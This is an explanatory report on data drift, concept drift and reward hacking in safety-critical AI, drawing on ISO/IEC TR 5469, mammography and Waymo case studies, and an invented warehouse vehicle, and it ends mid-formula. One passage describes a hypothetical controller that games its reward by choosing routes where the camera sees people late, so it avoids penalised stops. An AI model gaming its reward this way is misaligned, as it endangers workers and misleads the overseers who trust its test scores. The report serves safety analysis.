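# Data drift, concept drift and reward hacking as risk factors for AI components in safety-critical systems

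## How safety is assessed and what an AI component changes

An artificial intelligence (AI) component that passed its safety tests can still make a machine dangerous through data drift, concept drift or reward hacking. Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs after its developers trained or tested it. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, so that an answer that was right becomes wrong. In reward hacking, a model scores well on the reward used in training but does worse on the objective that the reward stands for. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists all three as risk factors.

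Knowing how engineers judge the safety of a machine without AI helps explain why data drift, concept drift and reward hacking cause problems.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. IEC (2004) contrasts two ways to protect an electric motor against overheating. A sensor that cuts the power when the windings get too hot is an example of functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat is not, because it protects the motor without having to respond to an input.

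TR 5469 takes its definitions from IEC 61508, the base standard. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and the current state of the art.

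A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. TR 5469 does not define "safe state" separately, but it is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause harm, such as when a blade has stopped. Some equipment reaches a safe state as soon as the power goes off, while other equipment needs continued action. HSE, the British regulator for workplace safety, gives emergency cooling as an example of such action.

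The IEC's basic guide uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. A hazard analysis defines the safety function: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it and how often anyone lifts the cover. The requirements for the function and its dependability must both be complete before anyone designs the interlock, a rule that a learned model cannot easily satisfy.

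### Random failures, systematic failures and the four integrity levels

If a relay in the interlock welds shut after years of use, that is a random hardware failure, and engineers can estimate its rate from experience with similar relays. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. For example, if a programmer typed 50 mm where the specification called for 5 mm, every copy of the machine will fail in the same way whenever someone lifts the cover by 20 mm.

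HSE recommends reliable hardware, redundancy and fault detection to protect against random failures. For systematic failures, it recommends a properly managed life cycle, from hazard evaluation to modification, along with independence between systems and diverse technology. A second identical computer helps when a chip burns out but not with the 50 mm typo, because it runs the same code.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), and each level has a target range for the rate of dangerous failures. For functions that must act continuously or more than once a year, this rate is measured per hour.

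| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The figures in years are for equipment that runs around the clock. Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's summary of the machinery standard, gives the same ranges for SIL 1 to SIL 3. The blade guard gets SIL 2 in the guide's example.

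The bottom of the SIL 4 range is the lowest failure target allowed for a single safety-related system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the definitions part of IEC 61508, explains that this limit reflects what relatively complex systems can achieve at present.

These rates cover systematic failures only by convention. IEC concedes that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified", but allows a manufacturer to claim the target rate if it has met all the requirements in the standard. Accepting good process in place of a measured rate is reasonable for conventional software, where engineers have decades of practice in keeping design errors out through specification, review and testing. It is much less clear how far this is justified for a model learned from data.

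### An example: the warehouse vehicle

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse where people also work on foot. A camera model, a neural network trained on images, determines at each moment whether the vehicle must brake for a person. A separate controller sets the route and speed. The developers trained the controller by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that shifts it towards behaviour that earns more reward. The reward is the number of pallets delivered per hour, minus a small penalty for every emergency stop.

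The developers want fast delivery that injures nobody. The reward is a proxy for this objective, a score they can measure.

In the terms defined above, the harm is a crushed leg, the hazard is a moving one-tonne vehicle, and the hazardous event is a collision with a person. The safety function is to detect the person and brake in time, and the safe state is a stationary vehicle.

TR 5469 covers AI in three roles, and the vehicle has two of them. The camera model is AI inside a safety function. The controller is AI that runs the equipment, while a safety function protects against its unsafe actions. The third role is AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions, which would apply if the company had an AI system write the braking software.

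The controller is not part of the safety function, but it affects how often that function fails. For functions that act rarely, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces guidance from IEC, calculates the hazard rate by multiplying the rate of demands on the safety function by the average probability that it fails on a demand. The same calculation works for a camera model on a vehicle that encounters people many times an hour. If the vehicle finds a person in its path ten times an hour, the model must miss fewer than one person in ten million encounters to stay under the SIL 2 ceiling of 10⁻⁶ per hour. If the controller then shifts to busier aisles and the vehicle encounters forty people an hour, the rate of dangerous failures quadruples even though the camera model has not changed.

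Multiplying the two numbers assumes that they are independent. In the vehicle they may well not be, because a controller that drives faster also gives the camera model blurrier images and less time.

### Why a learned model has no complete specification

Engineers can specify in advance that the vehicle must stop before it touches a person, and they can quantify the stopping distance. But nobody can list all the arrangements of pixels that show a person, who might be crouching behind a pallet, carrying a large sheet of cardboard, or visible only as half a torso at the edge of the frame. Developers instead collect images, attach the correct output (the label) to each, and use a training algorithm to fit a model to the collection.

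Steimers and Schneider (2022), of the German institute for occupational safety, point out in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* that a conventional development team interprets and implements a specification, whereas in machine learning the data set has to describe it implicitly. ISO/IEC list the lack of a prior specification first among the problems with verifying and validating AI.

A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the specification, and a reviewer cannot find it by reading. A reviewer can compare the blade guard's code with the sentence about 5 mm and see that they don't match, but there is no such sentence for the camera model. Training also introduces its own bias. ISO/IEC warn that reinforcing a model with more and more known instances steers it away from "less frequent, but still real, behaviours". This is undesirable for a safety function, since the rare situations may be exactly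 the ones in which it has to act.

Engineers can sometimes simplify the recognition task by restating the safety requirement. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot arm that must not reach for a human. Humans vary enormously in appearance. If the arm may instead grip only certain workpieces, the people around it are just as safe, and the system needs to recognise only objects that engineers can specify completely. Similarly, the warehouse vehicle might stop for anything in its path that is not bare floor. It would then also stop for scraps of packaging, and whether the company can accept that is as much a commercial question as a technical one.

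A learned model's errors are also systematic failures. Steimers and Schneider stress that AI systems work deterministically unless they keep learning in operation. If a fixed camera model misses the crouching worker in an image, it will do so every time it receives that image, in every vehicle of the fleet, and only changing the model will correct the error. The misses look random because the images arrive in no predictable order. The camera model's measured error rate therefore depends on both the model and the images it happens to receive.

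### What a test result measures

A little notation makes this exact. Let X be an input, such as a camera image, and Y the correct output for it, here "brake" or "do not brake". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each pair of input and correct output occurs. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

P(X) is how often each input turns up. P(Y|X) is how likely each output is to be the correct one, given that input. The model is a function f, and f(X) is the output it gives. A loss L(Y, f(X)) puts a number on each error. The simplest loss is 0 when the model is right and 1 when it is wrong. The expected loss R is the average over all cases:

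R(f) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ P(y|x) L(y, f(x))

With the simplest loss, R is the probability of an error. Statisticians call R "risk", which can be confusing because in safety assessment the word means the chance and severity of an injury.

R depends on both factors of the distribution, so it can get worse even when f does not change. A test averages the loss over a sample of cases. With enough independent cases, this average comes close to R for the distribution that the testers sampled from, but it may not be close to R for a different distribution.

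Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Consider only the moments when a person stands in the vehicle's path, so that every error is a missed person. Say the camera model misses one person in 10,000 in bright aisles and one in 100 in dim ones. The testers recorded 1% of their cases in dim aisles:

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002, or one miss in about 5,000 meetings.

The customer's warehouse has old lamps, and 20% of meetings there happen in dim aisles:

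0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0021, or one miss in about 480.

The model is ten times as dangerous per meeting as its test report suggests, and every line of the report is true.

Steimers and Schneider give a starker example of the same problem. A system that identifies people in photographs on social networks may fail to recognise workers in protective equipment because its training data included no such pictures.

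One weakness of R as a safety measure is that the simplest loss counts a needless stop and a missed person as equally bad, so a model can improve its R by braking less often in doubtful cases. Anyone who uses R in a safety argument has to weight dangerous errors more heavily in the loss or count them separately, as in the example. Deriving a defensible hourly failure rate from such a count takes a great deal of testing.

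### The risk factors in clause 8.4

TR 5469 places data drift, concept drift and reward hacking together in clause 8.4, under the title "Issues related to environments". The contents list in Standards Australia's *SA TR ISO/IEC 5469:2024* (2024), an identical national edition, shows how the clause divides:

- 8.4.1 deals with complex environments and vague specifications.
- 8.4.2 deals with changes in the environment, and has one part on data drift and one on concept drift.
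- 8.4.3 deals with learning from the environment, and has one part on reward hacking and one on safe exploration.

Safe exploration means learning by trial without taking dangerous actions. Steimers and Schneider point out that the problem extends beyond mobile robots. Software that controls an industrial process can do as much damage or more by trying out random settings, unless its developers disconnect it from the real process and train it in a simulation. Steimers and Schneider cover the same four problems as clause 8.4, which is unsurprising because they compared their list with work then under way in the committee that later published TR 5469.

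Each of the three main risk factors could arise in the warehouse vehicle:

- **Data drift.** Winter comes, the workers put on dark padded jackets, and the camera model receives images unlike those in its test.
- **Concept drift.** The company starts to load heavier pallets and the vehicle needs longer to stop, so an image of a person eight metres ahead, which used to require no action, now requires braking.
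- **Reward hacking.** Training leads the controller to prefer routes between tall racks, where the camera sees people late or not at all and so triggers fewer of the stops that cost reward.

Reward hacking differs from data drift and concept drift in its timing. Drift begins after the test, when operating conditions depart from those the testers sampled. A controller that exploits its reward may do so from its first day of service, and it will score extremely well on a test that measures pallets and emergency stops.

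Whether a change counts as data drift or concept drift also depends on which inputs the developers chose. The camera model receives only images, so heavier pallets change the right answer for the same input, which is concept drift. If the model also received the load's weight, heavier pallets would be new inputs, and the same change would count as data drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) uses the older term "hidden context" for conditions that affect the right answer but do not appear in the data.

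### Conflicting names for drift

Other authors writing about drift use these terms in different senses. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the definitions then in use, which conflicted. Several papers defined "covariate shift" as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. One defined it as a change in P(Y|X), which is nearly the opposite. Another gave two definitions that were not equivalent. The 2012 paper proposed "dataset shift" for any difference in the joint distribution, with narrower terms beneath it.

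Terminology remained inconsistent after the proposal. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, mentions the proposed scheme but uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y), citing the growing number of publications that do so. Ten years after the proposal, Bayram and colleagues still found "concept drift" used both for any change in P(X,Y) and for a change in P(Y|X) alone. TR 5469 and Steimers and Schneider use the pair "data drift" and "concept drift", which the table lists alongside the other names.

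| What changes | Name used here | Moreno-Torres and colleagues | Bayram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything in the joint distribution | drift | dataset shift | concept drift |
| The inputs, while the correct answer to each stays the same | data drift | covariate shift | virtual drift |
| The correct answer to a given input | concept drift | concept shift | real concept drift |

The rows match only roughly. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems in which the inputs cause the output, as when a customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In such problems, they use "concept shift" only when P(X) does not change. They considered problems in which both factors change at once impossible to solve at the time, and thought them rarer than the others. Bayram and colleagues say that the two often change together in practice.

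In the warehouse, for example, if more people walk the aisles before Christmas, images with people in them become more common, so P(X) changes. A blurred shape at the end of an aisle also becomes more likely to be a person than it was in October, so P(Y|X) changes for that image.

The choice of words can matter in a contract. A supplier who offers "concept drift detection" in the broad sense may deliver software that only compares today's images with last year's. This software would detect the padded jackets but could not detect the heavier pallets, because they do not change the images of the people in front of the vehicle.

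## Data drift: the inputs change

To see how data drift raises the failure rate of an unchanged model, write r(x) for the model's average loss on input x. The expected loss is then each input's loss weighted by how often the input occurs:

R(f) = Σₓ P(x) r(x)

When the model moves from the test to real use, the change in R is:

R_use − R_test = Σₓ [P_use(x) − P_test(x)] r(x)

If the correct answers stay the same, r(x) does too, and only the frequencies in the brackets change. The failure rate rises when inputs the model handles badly become more common. The name covariate shift comes from "covariate", a statistical term for an input variable.

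In the warehouse with old lamps, the camera model misses 1 person in 10,000 in lit aisles and 1 in 100 in dim ones. Its miss rate rose tenfold when the share of dim aisles grew from 1% to 20%. If every lamp failed, the model would miss 1 person in 100, which is fifty times the tested rate of 1 in 5,000.

Even in the test, the dim aisles accounted for 1% of the meetings but half of the misses. The testers can know the overall miss rate fairly well and still know very little about the rate in dim aisles, which matters most after the move. A test of 10,000 meetings includes about 100 in dim aisles, with perhaps a single miss. One miss in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 5.4% for the true rate there. At the upper end, the customer's vehicles would miss about one person in 90.

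### New proportions, new inputs and new class frequencies

In the example, dim aisles are familiar and only their share of the inputs changes. The testers have results for each group, so they can recompute the overall rate if they know the new shares.

In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a change in the mix of patients on three AI systems, using breast X-rays from three Swedish regions. Each system gives an examination a score, and the clinic chooses a threshold above which it recalls the woman for further tests. When the researchers set the threshold using only women aged 40 to 49 and applied it to the whole screening population, false positives rose by 130% to 232%, depending on the system, and detected cancers rose by 19% to 36%. The images and models were the same, and only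 the mix of ages differed.

Wholly new inputs are harder to handle. Suppose the customer opens a cold store and fog drifts into the aisles. The test contained no fog, so P_test(x) is zero for these images and nobody has measured r(x). The model might miss one person in a thousand, or all of them, and we cannot calculate the miss rate in fog by reweighting the old results.

The model still outputs an answer for each foggy image. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) warn in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that a system may keep making confident but wrong predictions on inputs unlike its training data. Steimers and Schneider explain that a classifier is usually reliable on inputs far from its decision boundary (the line between "brake" and "do not brake"), but only where there was plenty of training data. Elsewhere, its confidence means little because very few examples determined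 where the boundary runs.

The frequency of the classes can also change, which statisticians call label shift. P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), the distribution of images within each class, stays the same. In the warehouse, people become more or less common but look the same as before. Suppose the model detects 99% of people and brakes needlessly in 1% of empty views. If one view in ten contains a person, 92% of its stops are justified. If one view in a hundred does, only half of them are justified, and the staff may start asking for a less sensitive vehicle.

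Label shift overlaps with concept drift: the extra people in the aisles before Christmas are an example of both.

Challen and colleagues describe a model for predicting acute kidney injury that produced more false positives as the condition became rarer. They add that developers sometimes cause label shift on purpose by rebalancing the training data, because many models train best on roughly equal numbers of sick and healthy cases. Unless developers correct for this later, the model diagnoses a rare disease too often.

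### Sources of data drift

Steimers and Schneider list several causes of data drift, and a company can anticipate some of them better than others.

- **A replaced sensor.** The new part may have a different bias voltage, the steady voltage that sets a sensor's working point. This can shift all its readings. A person may see only a slightly brighter picture, but the model receives different numbers for every pixel.
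- **Lighting.** Lamps age, and low sun through a loading door can put a bright stripe across half the image.
- **Seasons.** Drift such as the arrival of the padded jackets comes back every year, so a model that did well from spring to autumn has not yet shown that it can cope with winter.
- **Operators.** People give a system inputs that its designers did not foresee. In the warehouse, someone might tape clear film over the camera to keep the dust off.
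- **Incomplete training data.** Here the world need not change at all, because the mismatch exists from the first day of use. Better data and retraining can correct it once somebody notices.

A company can require an engineer's approval before anyone replaces a camera, but it cannot control changes in the weather or test every condition in advance. Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022), in *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, give the example of a lane-keeping assistant, which must handle so many kinds of weather and road marking that engineers can only partly test it. Steimers and Schneider caution that even a diverse training set guarantees nothing about the data a model will receive in use.

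### Measurements from breast screening

Breast screening provides some of the clearest measurements of data drift, because clinics use several makes of scanner and later learn which women had cancer.

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues ran a commercial AI system on 55,916 past examinations from a Scottish screening service with five scanners of the same make and model (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, 2023). With a threshold set for the site, the system would at first have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month. The rate then jumped to between 24% and 39% on four of the scanners, on a different date for each. The researchers found from the image files that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the scanner's software. The AI system had not changed, and the upgrade did not impair the human readers' performance. Approval rules that cover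 only new hardware would have missed these upgrades.

The same thing happened more recently to a different product, Google's breast cancer screening system. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran it silently alongside the normal work of two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). They had set its thresholds using data from about 2016. In the first weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the team adjusted the thresholds, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

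The system still ranked cases as well as before. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer above one without, was 0.98 on both the old and the new data. The problem was the fixed cut-off. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift to newer scanners, changes in the human readers' behaviour and a different mix of cases, so data drift explains only part of the gap. In their older data, however, the scanner's effect is visible separately. The system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The Scottish scanners were also the newer model, and the AI system tested there had been calibrated on the older one.

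Data drift can cause too many recalls, which are costly and frightening, but it can also leave cancers undetected. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied the same threshold to 22,673 Swiss examinations from three makes of scanner. The AI system caught 90.5% of the cancers imaged on Siemens and GE scanners but only 65.7% of those imaged on Philips scanners. Of the 16 cancers that radiologists had found and the system missed, 12 came from Philips images. A separate threshold for Philips raised the detection rate on its scanners only to 77.1%, so recalibration alone did not solve the problem.

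The Philips group included only 35 cancers, and the 95% interval for the 65.7% figure runs from 48% to 81%. Blum and colleagues suspect that the system was trained on few Philips images, because an executive at the system's manufacturer said most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They also consider other explanations, such as differences in image processing.

A hospital cannot assume that another AI system would react to Philips images in the same way. All three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested did better on Philips images than on GE images. When the researchers applied a threshold set on Philips images to GE images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers. Applying a threshold set on GE images to Philips images raised false positives by 63% to 442%.

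Studies outside breast screening also find drops in performance, but they give less evidence about the cause. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 meta-analysis, compared results from controlled studies with results from clinical use. The sensitivity of commercial systems for detecting bleeding in the skull was 0.077 lower in clinical use, a relative drop of about 8%. The drop probably reflects several differences, including the patients, the scanning protocols and the image quality in emergencies.

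### When data drift is harmless

The formula for the change in R also shows that drift can be harmless. The failure rate stays the same if the inputs that become more common are as hard for the model as those they replace, and it falls if they are easier. If the customer repainted the racks, every image would change, but the model might recognise people just as well. New lamps would also change every image, but they would make the vehicle safer.

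Some medical models perform almost as well when they move to a new hospital. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review of six studies, a system for finding prostate cancer had a sensitivity of 96% on internal data and 95% on external data. Its specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears, fell from 68% to 67%. Challen and colleagues mention a sepsis detector trained on intensive care data that also worked in a community hospital.

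A model's overall score can stay stable while its errors change in a way that matters for safety. The same review includes a chest-scan model whose AUC hardly changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, but whose sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% while its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. In a safety function that stops a machine when it detects a person, such a change would mean fewer unnecessary stops but more undetected people.

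People therefore cannot reliably judge the danger by how different the new inputs look. In Scotland, an upgrade that did not trouble the radiologists roughly tripled the recall rate, while the prostate model still worked on an outside data set. Statistical tests can detect a change in P(X), but they do not by themselves show whether r(x) is high for the inputs that have become more common.

### Why a whole fleet can fail at once

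Vehicles with the same average failure rate can fail one at a time or all together. Suppose a company runs 100 vehicles and each fails, on average, on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, ten or more vehicles will practically never fail on the same day. If all the failures have the same trigger, such as thick fog, the entire fleet will fail together on one day in 1,000, on average.

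Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables several units that were supposed to fail separately. Vehicles that run the same model are especially prone to it because they share the model's weaknesses and often operate in the same surroundings. The Scottish service upgraded its scanners on different dates, so the researchers could see what had caused each jump in recalls. If it had upgraded them all on the same night, recalls would have jumped across those scanners at once.

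Common causes also undermine arguments for redundancy. Suppose the company adds a second camera model from another supplier, with the same miss rates as the first. Assume, generously, that the two models miss people independently of each other as long as the lighting is the same. An engineer might take the overall miss rate from the test and square it:

0.0002 × 0.0002 = 0.00000004, or one double miss in 25 million meetings.

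In the customer's warehouse, where 20% of meetings happen in dim aisles, the true figure is:

0.8 × 0.0001² + 0.2 × 0.01² ≈ 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

That is 500 times the engineer's figure. Part of the error existed before any drift, because darkness makes both models worse at the same time. Even in the test conditions, both would therefore miss the same person about once in a million meetings. Moving to the darker warehouse multiplies that rate by about twenty.

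### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat dark signals as four-way stops and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had prepared for dark signals, but they were far more common than usual.

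In a filing to California's public utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation began to far exceed their usual volume, and some vehicles stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the vehicle eventually drove on by itself. The count includes ordinary traffic jams, so not all of the stops were related to dark signals.

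*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a later hearing, describes the consequences. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a vehicle manually. The authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, as there were only 829 vehicles.

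By Waymo's account, its vehicles recognised the dark traffic signals in the vast majority of cases. The failure was in the remote support that all the vehicles shared. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 800 vehicles each send one request for help every four hours and the remote staff can answer 1,000 requests an hour. On a normal day, staff receive 200 requests an hour and nobody waits long. If a power cut causes each vehicle to send four requests an hour, staff receive 3,200 an hour and the backlog grows by 2,200 every hour.

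The expected loss R does not capture this, because it adds up errors case by case, as though each vehicle's outcome were independent of the others. A test of single vehicles at dark signals might have revealed no problem. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure had worked well during small power cuts, so that experience was misleading too.

Some of the stalled robotaxis then blocked other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). It argues that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of vehicles could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire.

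Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals and a way to mark an area as blacked out. These measures should help in the next power cut, but they do little for other unusual conditions. ABC7 San Francisco (2026), in *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, reported in July that the mayor wanted statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. In November, a storm flooded some of the city's streets. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several vehicles could not get through and caused traffic jams. They may have failed to recognise the water, or they may have recognised it and stopped before entering.

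That same week, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A statewide order makes sense for a fleet with common software, because if one vehicle handles a construction zone badly, the others are likely to do the same.

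## Concept drift: the correct answer changes

Concept drift can make a model fail on inputs it handled well in testing. The frequencies P(x) may stay the same while the average loss r(x) changes, because r(x) depends on which answers are correct:

R_use − R_test = Σₓ P(x) [r_use(x) − r_test(x)]

Reweighting the old test results works after data drift if the inputs are familiar, but it does not help after concept drift because the results are out of date.

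### A machine that runs faster

Steimers and Schneider give an example from machine safety. A model uses readings from a time-of-flight sensor, which measures distance by timing reflected light, to judge how close an operator may come to a machine. Someone then speeds up the machine without changing the model. The sensor readings stay the same, but the operator must now stay farther away.

Suppose the machine has a carriage that slides towards the operator. It takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, its stopping distance in metres is:

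d = 0.5v + v²/2

The first term is the distance the carriage covers before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. The carriage needs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 m to stop from 1 m/s, and 0.75 + 1.125 ≈ 1.9 m from 1.5 m/s.

If the operator stands 1.5 m away, the carriage could safely keep moving at the old speed but must brake at the new one. The correct answer has changed for every reading between 1.0 m and 1.9 m, and for no others. If 5% of readings fall in that band, a model that used to be perfect is now wrong 5% of the time, and every error is dangerous because the carriage keeps moving when it should brake.

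The model still triggers the brakes when the operator is 1.0 m away. The carriage then travels 0.75 m before the brakes act and hits the operator at about 1.3 m/s, which is faster than its previous top speed.

Concept drift can also be harmless. If someone slowed the carriage to 0.5 m/s, it would need less than 0.4 m to stop. The correct answer would again change for some readings, but the model would only stop the machine earlier than necessary.

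### Hidden variables

The laws of motion did not change when the machine sped up. The speed did, and the model does not receive the speed. If h stands for such a hidden variable, the relation that the model learned is an average over its values:

P(y|x) = Σₕ P(y|x,h) P(h|x)

Physics determines the first factor, the right answer for a given distance and speed. The second factor, how often each speed occurs, changed when someone altered the setting. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet et al., 2025), a survey of research on monitoring deployed models, describes concept drift as hard to detect because it is a change in an unobserved variable.

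If the model received the speed, the same event would be data drift, as with the weight of the pallets, because an operator 1.5 m from a carriage moving at 1.5 m/s would be a new input. A simple check could then flag any speed outside the tested range.

Adding speed as an input would not be enough to make the model safe. If the carriage moved at 1 m/s in all the training data, the model could not learn how speed affects the correct answer, and it might give the old answer at the new speed. The engineers would have to collect data at several speeds, or have the model estimate only the distance and leave the stopping calculation to conventional software.

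Some hidden variables are hard to measure. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, Cummings (2023) warns that an image classifier with old training data might label a school as a weapons facility. A building can change its use without looking different from above, so a sharper camera might not help.

### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

Researchers commonly distinguish four forms of concept drift by how a new relation replaces the old one. The medical examples in the table come from *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal. The letter groups the examples by cause, so they match the four forms only approximately.

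| Form | What happens | Machine example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The new relation replaces the old one at once | A technician raises the speed overnight | A hospital adopts a more sensitive test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, and a detectable level no longer means the same |
| Gradual | Both relations occur, and the new one becomes more common | Operators use a fast mode on more and more shifts | More patients take statins, which lower the risk of heart disease |
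| Incremental | The relation moves through intermediate stages | The brakes wear | Payment incentives lead hospitals to record sepsis more often |
| Recurring | An earlier relation returns | Operators use the fast mode every December | Influenza returns every winter |

Sudden drift leaves no time to collect new data. Challen and colleagues give the example of a drug that regulators withdraw for safety reasons. Engineers can edit a rule-based system by hand, but a learned system may keep recommending the old practice because it has no past cases of the new one to learn from.

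During gradual drift, a model's average error rate can understate the danger. If the carriage runs in fast mode on one shift in ten, the model's overall error rate is only 0.5%, but its error rate on that shift is 5%.

Incremental drift can be just as hard to notice. If wear reduces braking deceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.8 m/s², the stopping distance from 1 m/s grows from 1.0 m to about 1.1 m. No single day's change would be noticeable, but the operator has lost more than 10 cm of margin.

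Recurring drift is at least predictable. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using different models at different times of year. A company that instead retrains on the latest few months of data may enter December with a model trained on summer data.

### When a model changes the outcome it predicts

A model can itself cause concept drift if people act on its predictions. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* describes a plan for updating a model that helps diagnose heart attacks. It warns that using such a model changes the relation between its inputs and the outcomes, which makes the model less accurate.

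Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A model raises 160 alerts, 80 of them for these patients. The doctors treat everyone with an alert and save 60 of the 80 patients.

| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 160 | 160 |
| Patients with an alert who deteriorate | 80 | 20 |
| Patients without an alert who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
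| Precision (share of alerts that were right) | 80/160 = 50% | 20/160 = 12.5% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients with an alert) | 80/100 = 80% | 20/40 = 50% |

A manager who compares the records with the original test results will conclude that the model is broken. If the manager switches it off, 60 more patients will deteriorate in the next group of the same size. To judge the model properly, the hospital would need to know how the treated patients would have fared without treatment, but its records do not contain that information.

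The opposite mistake is to judge a system accurate when its own predictions helped cause the outcomes. Challen and colleagues describe a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative rather than curative treatment. If 100 such patients all die, the system's predictions look perfect, even if doctors could have cured 30 of them.

### When repeated retraining settles

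*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper analyses what happens when developers keep retraining a model on data that the model has influenced.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using that model. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data produced under the previous model:

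θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss over D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model again.

In one of the paper's examples, a bank charges higher interest to applicants who seem likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. We can quantify this by adapting a toy model from the paper. Suppose 70% of a group of applicants would default at the normal interest rate. For each percentage point by which the bank's predicted default rate exceeds 50%, the extra interest raises the true default rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

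The first model predicts a default rate of 70%, but the actual rate is 75%. The retrained model predicts 75%, and the actual rate rises to 76.25%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual rates both settle at about 76.7%. The model is now accurate, but more of the bank's customers default than before.

A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest possible error. If the bank predicted a 90% chance of default, 80% of the customers would default. The prediction would be ten percentage points too high, but the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170 because outcomes are easier to predict when most of them are the same. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error on the outcomes it influences. In this example, the optimal model harms the customers more than the stable one.

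Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if:

ε < γ/β

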